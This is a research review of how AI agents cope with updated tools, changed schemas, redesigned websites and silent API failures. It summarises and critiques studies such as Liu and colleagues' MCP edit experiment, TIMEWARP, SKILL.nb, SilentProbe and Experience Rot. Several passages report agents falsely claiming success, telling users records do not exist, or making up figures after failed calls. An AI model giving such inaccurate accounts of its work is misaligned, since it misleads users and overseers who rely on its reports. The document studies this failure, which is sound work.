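All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a replication, *BiasBusters*, also dates from 2025, so it is unclear whether models released in 2026 have the same preferences between rival tools. Some newer evidence concerns single tools. *Better Models*, a July 2026 blog post by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes a problem with Pi, a program for running coding agents. Pi's file-editing tool takes a list of edits, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that aren't in the schema, such as `requireUnique`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this.

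The fault depended heavily on context. Ronacher couldn't reproduce it with a fresh, simple request, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. In the failed calls he inspected, the old text and its replacement were correct, and only the extra fields were wrong. He suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its own coding program, or in something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler schema with one optional field, and the program silently discards fields it doesn't recognize. A model trained there would get used to that schema and would rarely be penalized for inventing a field.

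This is a hypothesis about a training process that Anthropic has not published, and the tests cover a single tool. But it fits Lv and colleagues' explanation of why reinforcement learning helped in their study, where a wrong call produced an error. If the environment repairs mistakes instead, reinforcement learning may do little to train the model to follow the schema exactly. A newer model may then perform worse than an older one when a supplier changes the structure of a tool's arguments.

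The fault disappeared when Ronacher switched on strict mode, which, as far as he can tell, prevents the model from writing any field the schema doesn't allow. Strict mode makes the arguments fit the schema, but the model still has to decide from the tools' wording which one to call and what values to give it.

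## What happens to an agent's results when its tools are updated?

An agent that picks the right tool can still fail its task, because it also has to fill in the arguments, make calls in a workable order and interpret the results. An update can disturb any of these steps. Researchers measure the overall effect by giving an agent the same tasks with two versions of its tools and comparing the scores.

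ToolEVO (2024), an early study of tool updates, changed the names, arguments and response formats of tools on the server while the model's prompt still described the old versions. The model had to work out from the errors what had changed, and ToolEVO trained it to do so by letting it explore many sequences of calls. Later studies give the agent the current definitions, as a client does when it fetches an up-to-date tool list through MCP. The agent can then read about most changes before it acts, so these studies measure whether it does the job as well as before.

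### An experiment on 123 servers

Liu and colleagues followed their survey of MCP servers with an experiment on agents. They selected 123 servers that needed no access key, with 1,272 tools in total. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote tasks that combined several servers, and 201 tasks passed the researchers' checks. On average, a task required 4.4 tool calls, and the agent had about 26 tools to choose from.

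Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then edited the servers' source code in rounds, each time applying one of eleven kinds of edit that the researchers had derived from real version histories. Four kinds add, replace, remove or reorganize tools, four change the arguments, and three only reword descriptions. The researchers told Claude to keep the original functions working, and DeepSeek-Chat generated test cases to check the edited tools. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds of edits.

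DeepSeek-Chat also graded the runs for task fulfillment on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or 8 means the agent met 70% to 80% of the task's requirements perfectly, so a one-point drop corresponds to roughly one requirement in ten.

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
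| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Seven of the twelve models lost between 10% and 16% of their starting score. Newer models started from higher scores but often lost a similar share, as GPT-5.4 did compared with GPT-4o. The losses built up gradually. After three rounds, GPT-5.4's score had fallen to 6.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 6.61.

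Liu and colleagues attribute the weakest models' stable scores to their limited capabilities, since the score of an agent that rarely completes a task cannot fall far. This does not explain why Gemma 4 31B's score did not fall, since it started at almost the same score as GPT-4o.

The paper also ranks the models by a combined score, which it calls the Evolutionary Competency Score. For each task *u*, it takes the mean μ of a model's scores with the three versions of the tools and subtracts their standard deviation σ. It then averages the result over all *N* tasks:

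$$\text{ECS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{u=1}^{N} (\mu_u - \sigma_u)$$

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, 6.09, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 5.22 and GPT-5.4 at 5.20. But the score can mislead an operator who mainly wants tasks done. Gemma 4 31B ranks above GPT-5.1 (4.45 against 4.32), although GPT-5.1 fulfilled more of its tasks with every version of the tools. The standard deviation also lowers the score of a model whose results improve after an update.

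### What went wrong in the failed runs

Liu and colleagues sorted the three strongest models' failed runs by type of error. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step or getting stuck in a loop, and reasoning errors, such as misreading a tool's result, both rose by about 35%. (The paper gives the figures as 34.1% and 35.6% but is inconsistent about which belongs to which type.) Malformed calls and choices of an unsuitable tool did not rise significantly. A program that only checks whether calls fit the schema would therefore miss most of the additional failures.

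In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the five latest papers on embodied AI and publish them as a web page. With the original tools, it fetched a page of search results, published the list and scored 10. The description of the fetching tool was then edited to mention a "configurable request body". This time the agent added two invalid options to the search address and couldn't retrieve the page. After several more failed calls, it published a list of mostly 2023 papers and scored 3. The fetching tool accepts any web address, so its schema would not have exposed the mistake. However, one run with each description isn't enough to establish that the new description caused the mistake.

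Adding a module for planning, reflection or memory raised GPT-5.4's score after five rounds from 6.24 to between 6.52 and 6.71, still below the 7.23 it achieved with the original tools. The experiment did not test the modules with the original tools, so they may make the agent better at these tasks in general.

### Which edits did the damage

Nine of the eleven kinds of edit lowered the three models' scores. Adding a tool lowered them most (−0.96), followed by adding a tool and rewording related descriptions (−0.90) and rewording a tool's own description (−0.81). Removing a tool (−0.13), removing arguments (+0.08) and replacing a tool (+0.10) made little difference.

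An agent can do worse after gaining a tool, even though all its old tools still work, because the new tool changes the input for every choice the agent makes. If the payment company in the refund example added a `check_refund_status` tool, the refund agent might start checking the status before every refund, find nothing and pass the case to staff.

The figures for individual edits are better read as a rough ranking than as measured effects. A server often went through several edits between tests, and Liu and colleagues divided the change in score equally among those edits, so a harmless edit that often accompanied a harmful one would look harmful too. The sizes are also hard to reconcile with the overall result, because the three models lost an average of 0.80 points over all five rounds, which is less than the paper attributes to adding a tool alone.

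### Weak points of the experiment

The edits were probably larger than those in an ordinary update. Liu and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to make "maximum functional/contextual changes" within the server's original purpose, whereas real developers often just reword a description or add an optional argument. To show that the edits were realistic, the researchers compared the changed code with real updates. On two of three measures, the artificial edits resembled real updates more closely than consecutive real updates resembled each other. This suggests they were the right kind of edit, but it is weak evidence of how much they changed the agent's task.

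The tasks also favor the original tools. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks from the original tool definitions, and the researchers kept only those that seemed solvable with those tools. An agent might score lower with an equally good set of tools if the tasks were written for another set. Writing half of the tasks from the edited tools would have shown how much of the loss comes from this mismatch.

The grading instructions also contradict each other. Under one, the judge should count a requirement as met even if the agent took a redundant path. Under a later one, the judge should give no credit for any part of the task that involved a redundant call. After the edits, GPT-5.4 made many more unnecessary calls, and its score for efficient planning fell from 5.71 to 3.87. Some of its loss in task fulfillment may therefore reflect wasted calls rather than worse results for the user. Three human experts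 ranked the runs in much the same order as the judge, with average rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 for the three strongest models, where 1 means identical rankings. This agreement is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger losses. The scores are averages of five evaluations, and the variances between evaluations were 0.05 for GPT-5.4 with the original tools and 0.13 after five rounds. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

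$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.13}{5}} \approx 0.19$$

GPT-5.4's loss of 0.99 points is about five times the standard error, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's loss is more than four times the standard error. Claude Opus 4.6's loss is less than twice the standard error, so Opus may not have declined. The three small gains in the table could also be due to chance.

This calculation covers run-to-run variance only if the agents repeated the tasks for each evaluation. The paper's phrase "five independent evaluations" could also mean that the judge graded the same runs five times. In that case, the variances would measure the judge's consistency rather than the agents' variation.

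### Older versions of real servers

Liu and colleagues also tested the three strongest models on 50 older versions of real servers, using 86 of the tasks. All three scored lower than with the current versions. GPT-5.4 dropped from 7.56 to 6.63, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.33 to 6.47, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 7.40 to 7.10. They take this as confirmation that the problems from the simulated edits also occur in practice.

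But the real updates went in the opposite direction, from the historical versions to the current ones. Agents scored higher on the current versions, but this doesn't show that the updates helped them either, because the tasks were written for the current tools and an older version may lack a function that a task needs. The test does confirm that scores depend on the version of the tools, even for strong models. It is still unknown whether real updates make agents worse at work they did well before. A better test would start with tasks written for the older versions and then install the updates.

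### Smaller edits to single calls

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tests milder changes in a simpler setting. It uses 300 dialogues from DICE-Bench, where the details for a tool call are scattered across a conversation, and 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The changes add outdated examples or marketing language to tool descriptions, rename or reorder arguments, and list extra tools with similar descriptions, but the original tools' functions stay the same.

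After the changes, the researchers' main model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed 22 dialogues and 45 requests that it had previously handled correctly. The requests had stronger edits, with three extra tools instead of one. The researchers also tested each type of change separately on the dialogues.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 |
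| Arguments only | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 |
| One extra tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 |

The first two losses amount to four and two dialogues. Accuracy before the changes also varied by a percentage point between these runs on the same input, so both losses could easily be noise. The extra tool accounts for nearly all of the combined loss, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that added tools do the most damage.

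However, each dialogue originally came with exactly one tool. Adding a second meant the model had to choose between tools, which is a bigger change than going from 26 tools to 27. The result therefore doesn't show how much one more tool would hurt the performance of an agent that already has many.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues then tried to repair the failed calls without retraining the model. A program checks whether the call names an available tool and whether its arguments fit the schema. If the call has no tool name, the program prompts the model to choose again from the list. It then gives the model the faulty call and a list of its errors, and prompts it for a corrected version.

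The repair recovered 19 of the 22 failed dialogues and 33 of the 45 failed requests, and it broke none of the calls that were already correct. Overall accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on the dialogues and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the requests. Asking the model a second time raised accuracy to only 72.7% and 61.0%. The repair used 33% more tokens on the dialogues and 47% more on the requests.

Part of the improvement came from fixing 10 dialogues and 12 requests that the model had failed with the original tools, so the repair would probably have raised accuracy even if the tools had not been updated.

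The high recovery rate also suggests that the extra tools often caused harm by leading the model to leave a call to the right tool incomplete, or to name no tool at all. The repair normally keeps whichever tool the model has named, so most of the calls it recovered probably didn't name the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that malformed calls hardly increased. Their error analysis covered much stronger models, and their tasks took several steps, so an agent could correct a rejected call. Checking and repairing calls is therefore likely to help a small model more than a large one. GPT-4o mini, for example, lost only 2.5 percentage points on the 200 requests (from 86.5% to 84.0%), and repair recovered 2 of those points.

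How well the method works also depends on how the model fails. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger relative of the main model, recovered 33 of 38 failed requests, but Llama 4 Scout recovered only 1 of 11 because it often gave no usable tool name. With any model, the repair never starts if the faulty call is still valid, as it would be if a supplier switched from euros to cents.

### Why another study found almost no effect

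Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, seem to contradict these results. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require skills such as web browsing and reading files, and τ-bench simulates customer service, from which they used 26 airline tasks. They measured robustness to changes in the environment as

$$R_{\text{env}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the changes}}{\text{accuracy without them}},\ 1\right)$$

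and used the same ratio for robustness to tool faults. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench in both respects and also did well on GAIA. For comparison, GPT-5.4's scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment give a ratio of 6.24 / 7.23 ≈ 0.86, although those scores give credit for partly completed tasks and Rabanser and colleagues' do not.

The results differ mainly because the studies changed different things. In the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues mostly altered the format of the tools and their results. The field `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the result was nested inside an extra layer of structure. They also renamed arguments, but the test software translated the new names back before running each call. On GAIA, they reformatted the questions and search results and added irrelevant text to web pages. They did not add tools or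 change what existing tools did.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues likewise found that renaming arguments did almost no harm. Current models seem to handle new formats and names well when they can read the new definitions. The larger losses came from added tools and, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, from reworded descriptions.

The evidence on rewording tool descriptions is mixed. Rewording had little effect in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' dialogues, but the edits were mild and each task needed only one tool call. Rabanser and colleagues found that several models handled faults and new formats well but did noticeably worse when the user's instructions were rephrased. Tool descriptions are part of the same input as the instructions, so thoroughly rewriting them might have a similar effect, but none of the studies tested this directly.

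The fault test was also fairly gentle. The test software caused a fault in 20% of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times before the agent saw the error. According to the published procedure, these retries succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls in which a fault reached the agent was therefore only

$$0.20 \times 0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 = 0.021$$

or about 2%. In a task with five calls, the agent would encounter no fault at all in nine runs out of ten. High scores on this test say little about how an agent copes when a supplier withdraws a tool for good.

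With only 26 airline tasks, one additional failure lowers accuracy by almost four percentage points, so the test could also miss small losses. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use. They list API version changes, database schema changes and shifting document layouts as missing, so their near-perfect scores are not evidence that agents can handle a new version of an API. They recommend repeating tests at regular intervals as the environment changes.

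None of the three studies includes a model released after May 2026. The newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which only Rabanser and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell only slightly, which suggests that a strong model can stay fairly stable through many edits. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with a slightly higher score and lost almost three times as much. Operators can't assume that a newer model with better scores on fixed tools will also be more stable when the tools are updated.

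## How do web agents cope when pages change?

Some agents have no tool for a job, so they use a website through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would. A web page has no schema or version number, so the agent has to work out from the page itself what it can do there. El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) point out in *SKILL.nb* that API suppliers typically announce breaking changes, while websites can change without notice in ways that break automation.

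### What a web agent reads

The agent's program can show the model a page in several forms. HTML is the code the browser receives from the site. The accessibility tree is a shorter outline, built by the browser for screen readers, that lists the name and role of each heading, link and button. A screenshot shows the page as a person sees it. Some programs also draw a number on each element in the screenshot, so the model can choose element 8 instead of estimating where to click.

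A redesign can change a page's screenshot, accessibility tree and HTML to different degrees. In version 15.7 of GitLab, a platform for software projects, users look up a project's past changes by clicking a link that reads "48 Commits". Version 16.11 has a separate "History" button, and version 18.9 moves that button and gives it a hidden HTML label that makes it easier for programs to find. Both updates change the screenshot and the HTML. In the accessibility tree, the first update replaces a link's name, but the second probably changes little except the order of the elements. The task and the project's data stay the same.

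### The same tasks on six designs

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, March 2026) tested agents on a wiki, a news site and a shop, each with six designs. Designs 1 to 5 imitate websites from different periods between about 2000 and today, and design 6 is a minimal interface. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every design. Goals include looking up a fact, counting search results and ordering a product.

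Across the shop's five historical designs, the average number of interactive elements per page ranges from 20.7 to 34.7, a factor of 1.7. Design 6, which doesn't represent any period, averages 4.4, and including it widens the range to a factor of about eight. Some differences in how the sites work may matter more than these counts. For example, the oldest wiki has its search box at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles, while the newest news site hides the search box behind an icon.

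The table shows the share of tasks that two models completed without extra training.

| Model and form of the page | Design 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, numbered screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
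| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, numbered screenshot | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

With numbered screenshots, Qwen's success depended heavily on the design. With text, the differences were much smaller, and chance could explain most of them. The benchmark sets aside 768 of its 1,386 tasks for training, which leaves 103 goals per design, and the agents attempted each goal three times. At a success rate of 25%, the standard error of a score is at most

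$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{309}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. The best and worst of six such scores could then differ by about 6 points on average even if the design had no effect. The text rows in the table have ranges of 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Ishmam and Marino also report a "flip rate", the share of goals that an agent completes in at least one design and fails in at least one other. It was 75.3% for Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, and they attribute the flips to the designs. But this model completed only about 20% of tasks. If it had a 20% chance on every goal in every design, the share of flipped goals after one attempt per design would be

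$$1 - 0.2^6 - 0.8^6 \approx 0.74$$

so a high flip rate is weak evidence that the designs caused the failures.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design, which Ishmam and Marino take as evidence that the designs don't make the goals harder. But the participants first tried each task in only one design, and repeated only the failed and the more challenging tasks in all six. The identical scores therefore depend partly on assuming that a task that is easy in one design is easy in the others.

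### Training on several designs

To train agents on all six designs, Ishmam and Marino needed examples of successful runs in each. A recorded run works in only one design, so they used plans that can apply to all six, such as "search for the article, then check its date". Language models drafted a plan for each goal, people corrected it while using one design, and GPT-5 then carried it out in every design. Correcting a plan took 27 seconds per goal on average, compared with almost two minutes for recording runs by hand.

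The smaller models learned from GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its actions. The next table shows the results for Qwen-3 4B, which read the accessibility tree.

| Training data | Design 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
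| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training the model on one design barely improved its score on that design and lowered its scores on most others. After training on design 1, its score on design 5 was about half what it had been without training. Lv and colleagues observed a similar problem, in which fine-tuned models kept calling tools by their old names.

Training on five designs also helped with design 6, which the model had not seen. But that training set was about five times as large, and the extra examples probably account for part of the gain. Even on design 5, which both models had seen, the model trained on five designs scored 31.0%, while the one trained on design 5 alone scored 20.1%. For Qwen-3 4B, training on more designs helped only when the examples included the reasoning, plans and notes as well as the actions. With all of these included,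 training on six designs instead of one raised its average from 20.4% to 37.7%. With only the actions, it averaged 18.5% after training on all six and 19.5% after training on one.

The method didn't help every model. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.7% to 27.0%, but the "thinking" version of Qwen-3 4B fell slightly, from 28.8% to 27.4%. However, the Qwen model's scores varied less across designs, with the gap between the best and worst shrinking from 6.8 to 2.0 points.

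All the agents tested were small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and without training, each completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. Frontier models may cope much better. GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of its 768 runs as a teacher, but it was given a corrected plan and the expected answer, so this doesn't show how well it would handle a redesigned page without that help.

### A real upgrade with stored workflows

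El Hattami and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-5.3 Codex, on a real software upgrade. They gave it 180 tasks on GitLab 15.7, then upgraded the site to 16.11 and 18.9 with GitLab's official procedure, keeping the data. Each agent used one of three methods to store what it learned from earlier tasks. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank add past workflows or lessons to the model's input as advice. SKILL.nb, the researchers' own method, stores each workflow as a notebook of steps.

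In the "fresh" runs, an agent started on the new version with an empty memory, while in the other runs it used the memory it had built on 15.7.

| Method | 16.11, fresh | 16.11, old memory | 18.9, fresh | 18.9, old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.3% | 33.9% | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

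Old memories lowered the scores of the two existing methods by between 10.6 and 14.4 points. All three methods did better in fresh runs on the newer versions than on version 15.7, so the new interface was not harder in itself. The logs the researchers inspected suggest that the old memories often contained details of the old page, such as element identifiers that no longer matched.

SKILL.nb avoids most of this because each step contains a goal, a written procedure and sometimes code, with checks before and after. If the code can't find the "48 Commits" link, for example, the agent can follow the written procedure or work from the goal, which is to open the project's history.

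The 11 to 14 points probably overstate the harm from the old memories. An agent that started fresh could presumably keep learning as it worked through the 180 tasks, but when an agent had an old memory, the researchers discarded anything new it learned after each task. The test therefore compares old lessons with new ones and doesn't show whether an old memory is worse than none. Including CodeAct, a method without lasting memory, could have shown this, but the researchers left it out of the upgrade test.

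They also didn't rerun the agents with frozen memories on 15.7, so some of the loss could come from reusing a memory rather than from the upgrade. Another experiment suggests this effect is small. When the agents repeated a larger set of tasks with reworded requests but no upgrade, Agent Workflow Memory lost 2.6 points in the second round and ReasoningBank lost 0.4. The confidence intervals are wide (32% to 46% for ReasoningBank's old memory on 18.9, and 43% to 57% for its fresh run), but both existing methods' scores fell on both versions.

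### When the content changes

Redesigns change how an agent reaches a result, while content changes can alter the result itself. If a shop lowers the price of one kettle, a test that stores an old answer for the cheapest kettle may mark the correct choice as wrong. Anyone who can edit a page or post on it can also add content meant to mislead an agent.

A site can also block an agent or become unreachable, leaving the agent with no page to interpret. Consent banners are closer to a layout change, since the content is still there but the agent may have to dismiss the banner first. The newest shop in Ishmam and Marino's benchmark has pop-up ads that get in the way like consent banners, but the researchers did not measure the ads' effect separately.

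In *WebFovea* (2026), an agent attempted 100 public tasks on live sites and answered about 55 correctly in at least one run. In 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition, and the researchers could not reach 16 sites from their network. The agent's own limitations and wrong decisions explained the failures in only about 13 tasks. A low score on an old benchmark may therefore be due more to problems with the benchmark than to the agent's mistakes.

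Estimates of how quickly tasks expire depend on what counts as expired. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, has more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. According to *WebForge* (2026), an earlier study found that 12% of a sample of these tasks had expired within a year. At that rate, about 23% would expire in two years. But when Xue, Qi and colleagues checked 650 of the tasks about two years after the benchmark appeared, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025). Their figure is higher partly because it includes tasks for which only the recorded route had changed, some of which an agent could still complete by another route.

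### How live benchmarks handle stale tasks

Some benchmarks look for stale tasks by replaying recorded runs. *WebCanvas* (2024) did this on a schedule, with human checks, and repaired 18 tasks in three months. *PersonaTrail* (2026) keeps a task if at least three replays reach the recorded final page. Otherwise, a capable model receives the target and tries to reach it, which distinguishes tasks whose route has changed from tasks that are now impossible. *PersonaTrail* then tries to revive the tasks that fail both checks.

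Other benchmarks use tasks that are less likely to expire. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has broad questions that agents can answer from any suitable site, and its automated judge can handle answers that change over time. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) also favors tasks that don't depend on one site, and it archives every version of the benchmark so that old results "remain interpretable and reproducible". An archive makes old results easier to interpret, but researchers can't reproduce them if the websites have changed since.

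Grading methods can also become outdated. *WebLists* (2025) uses a separate script for each website and claims that its measurements do not degrade over time. This seems optimistic, because Xue and colleagues warn that strict success rules are sensitive to new features and changed URLs.

When a benchmark is not regularly maintained, evaluators make their own corrections and their scores stop being comparable. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes this problem with WebVoyager, a popular benchmark that its creators have not actively maintained. The developers of one agent excluded 55 tasks as "impossible", though many were merely difficult. Another team changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier.

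Even careful maintenance makes these benchmarks less useful for studying change, because replacing tasks after a site changes removes many of the cases where an agent would have had to adapt. Xue and colleagues also left out sites with strong bot protection, which agents may well encounter in real use. A stable score on a maintained benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle changing pages.

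### Copies of websites

Researchers can keep tasks from going out of date by testing agents on copies of websites, but copies are less realistic. Mind2Web originally used saved pages, so an agent could follow only the recorded route. The Internet Archive has a similar limitation, since a link to a page that it never saved leads to an error. WebArena hosts working sites that agents can explore freely, but such sites take a lot of work to build and a lot of storage (its copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB), so WebArena covers only a few.

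A single copy of a site also never changes, so to study redesigns, researchers need either several versions of the site, as in the GitLab test, or a way to alter one feature at a time. *WebPageBench* (2026) takes the second approach, using a switch that replaces one control on a page while the request and the conditions for success stay the same. Researchers can then attribute a difference in success to that control, provided there are enough runs to rule out chance.

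When a familiar action stops working on an altered page, agents may repeat it or report success anyway. In *StressWeb* (2026), agents repeated exactly the same action at least once in 58.4% of runs on normal pages. The share rose to only 61.7% on pages with an altered underlying structure, but to about 96% in the most disruptive settings. Some agents also stopped early and confidently reported success. In WebPageBench, too, agents claimed success far more often than could be confirmed from the page's own event log.

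## Why do agents miss changes that raise no error?

The service can prevent harm from a silent change by rejecting calls that no longer fit, and the agent can prevent it by checking what its calls did. Experiments from late 2026 suggest that both safeguards often fail.

### Services that accept wrong values

A service can reject a wrong value automatically only if a program can check the rule for that value, such as a list of allowed values or a number range. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such rules in 2,501 public descriptions of web APIs. Of the 721,320 parameters (the arguments of a call), 7.5% had a list of allowed values and 15.2% had at least one machine-checkable rule. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in the explanatory text, where a person or a model can read it but a validator can't enforce it.

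The researchers then tested live services from 27 vendors. For each parameter, they compared a call without it, a call with a valid value and a call with a slightly wrong value that a model might write. The service had interpreted the wrong value correctly if the result matched that of the valid call, and had ignored it if the result matched that of the call without the parameter. An empty result also counted as a silent failure if the valid value returned results.

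One people-search service showed both kinds of failure without returning an error. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people when it used the vendor's own terms, `vp` and `51,200`. With `vice_president` it found nobody. With `51-200` it found 160,884 people, the same number as with no limit on company size.

When a rule existed only in text, 44 of the 61 calls that broke it failed silently, while all 111 calls that broke a rule a program could check produced an error. (The paper calls both counts "parameters", but it scored only 71 parameters in total, so they must be calls.) However, 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, a platform that checks each call against the schema before passing it to the vendor. The result therefore shows what such a check can catch, but not how the vendors would have treated the same calls if an agent had sent them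 directly. The authors are also affiliated with the company that runs Monid, and they tested only services available through it.

The study tested wrong values rather than updates, but an update can make a correct value wrong. In a small extra test, four of five services also ignored a parameter that their schema didn't declare. So if a supplier renames a parameter, an agent that still uses the old name may get a normal-looking result.

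One tool description gave a single example of a department name, although the service accepted at least 18. In all 88 attempts, across twelve models, the agent chose a name that returned no results. After the accepted names were added to the schema, this happened in 0 of 89 attempts. Models recovered poorly from these failures. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried a different value only 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of these runs, it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

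An incomplete list of options can mislead an agent even when the search returns results. The description of one car search gave the options as "used or new", but the search also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used cars in all 23 attempts. A supplier who adds an option without updating the description could cause the same mistake.

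### Plausible wrong values

Agents notice errors much more reliably than wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, inserting at most one fault per trial. Timeouts, missing tools and rejected argument names produced explicit errors. A fourth kind of fault kept the form of the result but made its content wrong, such as by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

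The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked properly. A wrong value therefore raised the rate by 32 points, about half as much as an explicit error did. Another language model judged these reactions from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. That model agreed with a human in 85.9% of the cases that both judged.

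More reasoning didn't help. Models that reason before answering noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts that don't. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it comes from only three pairs of models and most of the difference was in one pair.

A supplier's change may be harder to notice than these faults. Kraishan altered one result and left later calls intact, so an agent could come across a contradiction. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that fault-injection tests differ in whether later calls reveal the true state in time, too late or never. If the order company in the refund example switches from euros to cents, every later call to `get_order` will also return cents, with no contradiction to notice. However, a price that is suddenly a hundred times higher may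 look more suspicious than one that is 20% higher.

### When experience goes out of date

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that agents that had used a tool successfully failed to notice when it changed. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Some changes renamed a field, replaced an event's end time with a duration or replaced the allowed values. Others kept the tool definition identical but changed what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. The tools returned the same confirmation for a correct call as for one that fitted only the other version.

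Six models attempted tasks under three conditions: the agent had just completed a similar task on the same version of the service (valid experience), had done so on the other version (out-of-date experience), or had done no earlier task (no experience). The agents did the earlier tasks themselves, and only successful attempts counted. The study tested every change in both directions, so one version being harder could not explain the differences. The researchers excluded 136 of the study's 12,624 episodes, which included tests of memory and remedies.

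In one calendar run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event and listed the participants under `attendees`, as the service required. The service then renamed this field to `guests`. For the next event, the model received a tool definition that listed `guests`, but it wrote `attendees` again. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. The model told the user it had scheduled the event successfully. When run without the earlier task, the same model used `guests` correctly.

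The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed correctly. "Complete" documentation explains every field and value, while "incomplete" documentation gives the range of a number, such as 1 to 4, but not its meaning.

| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: a number changes its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
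| Complete: a field or value changes, and only the documentation lists it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete: a field or value changes, and the tool definition lists it | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete: a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess how months were numbered. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with out-of-date experience always used the old numbering on their first attempt instead of guessing.

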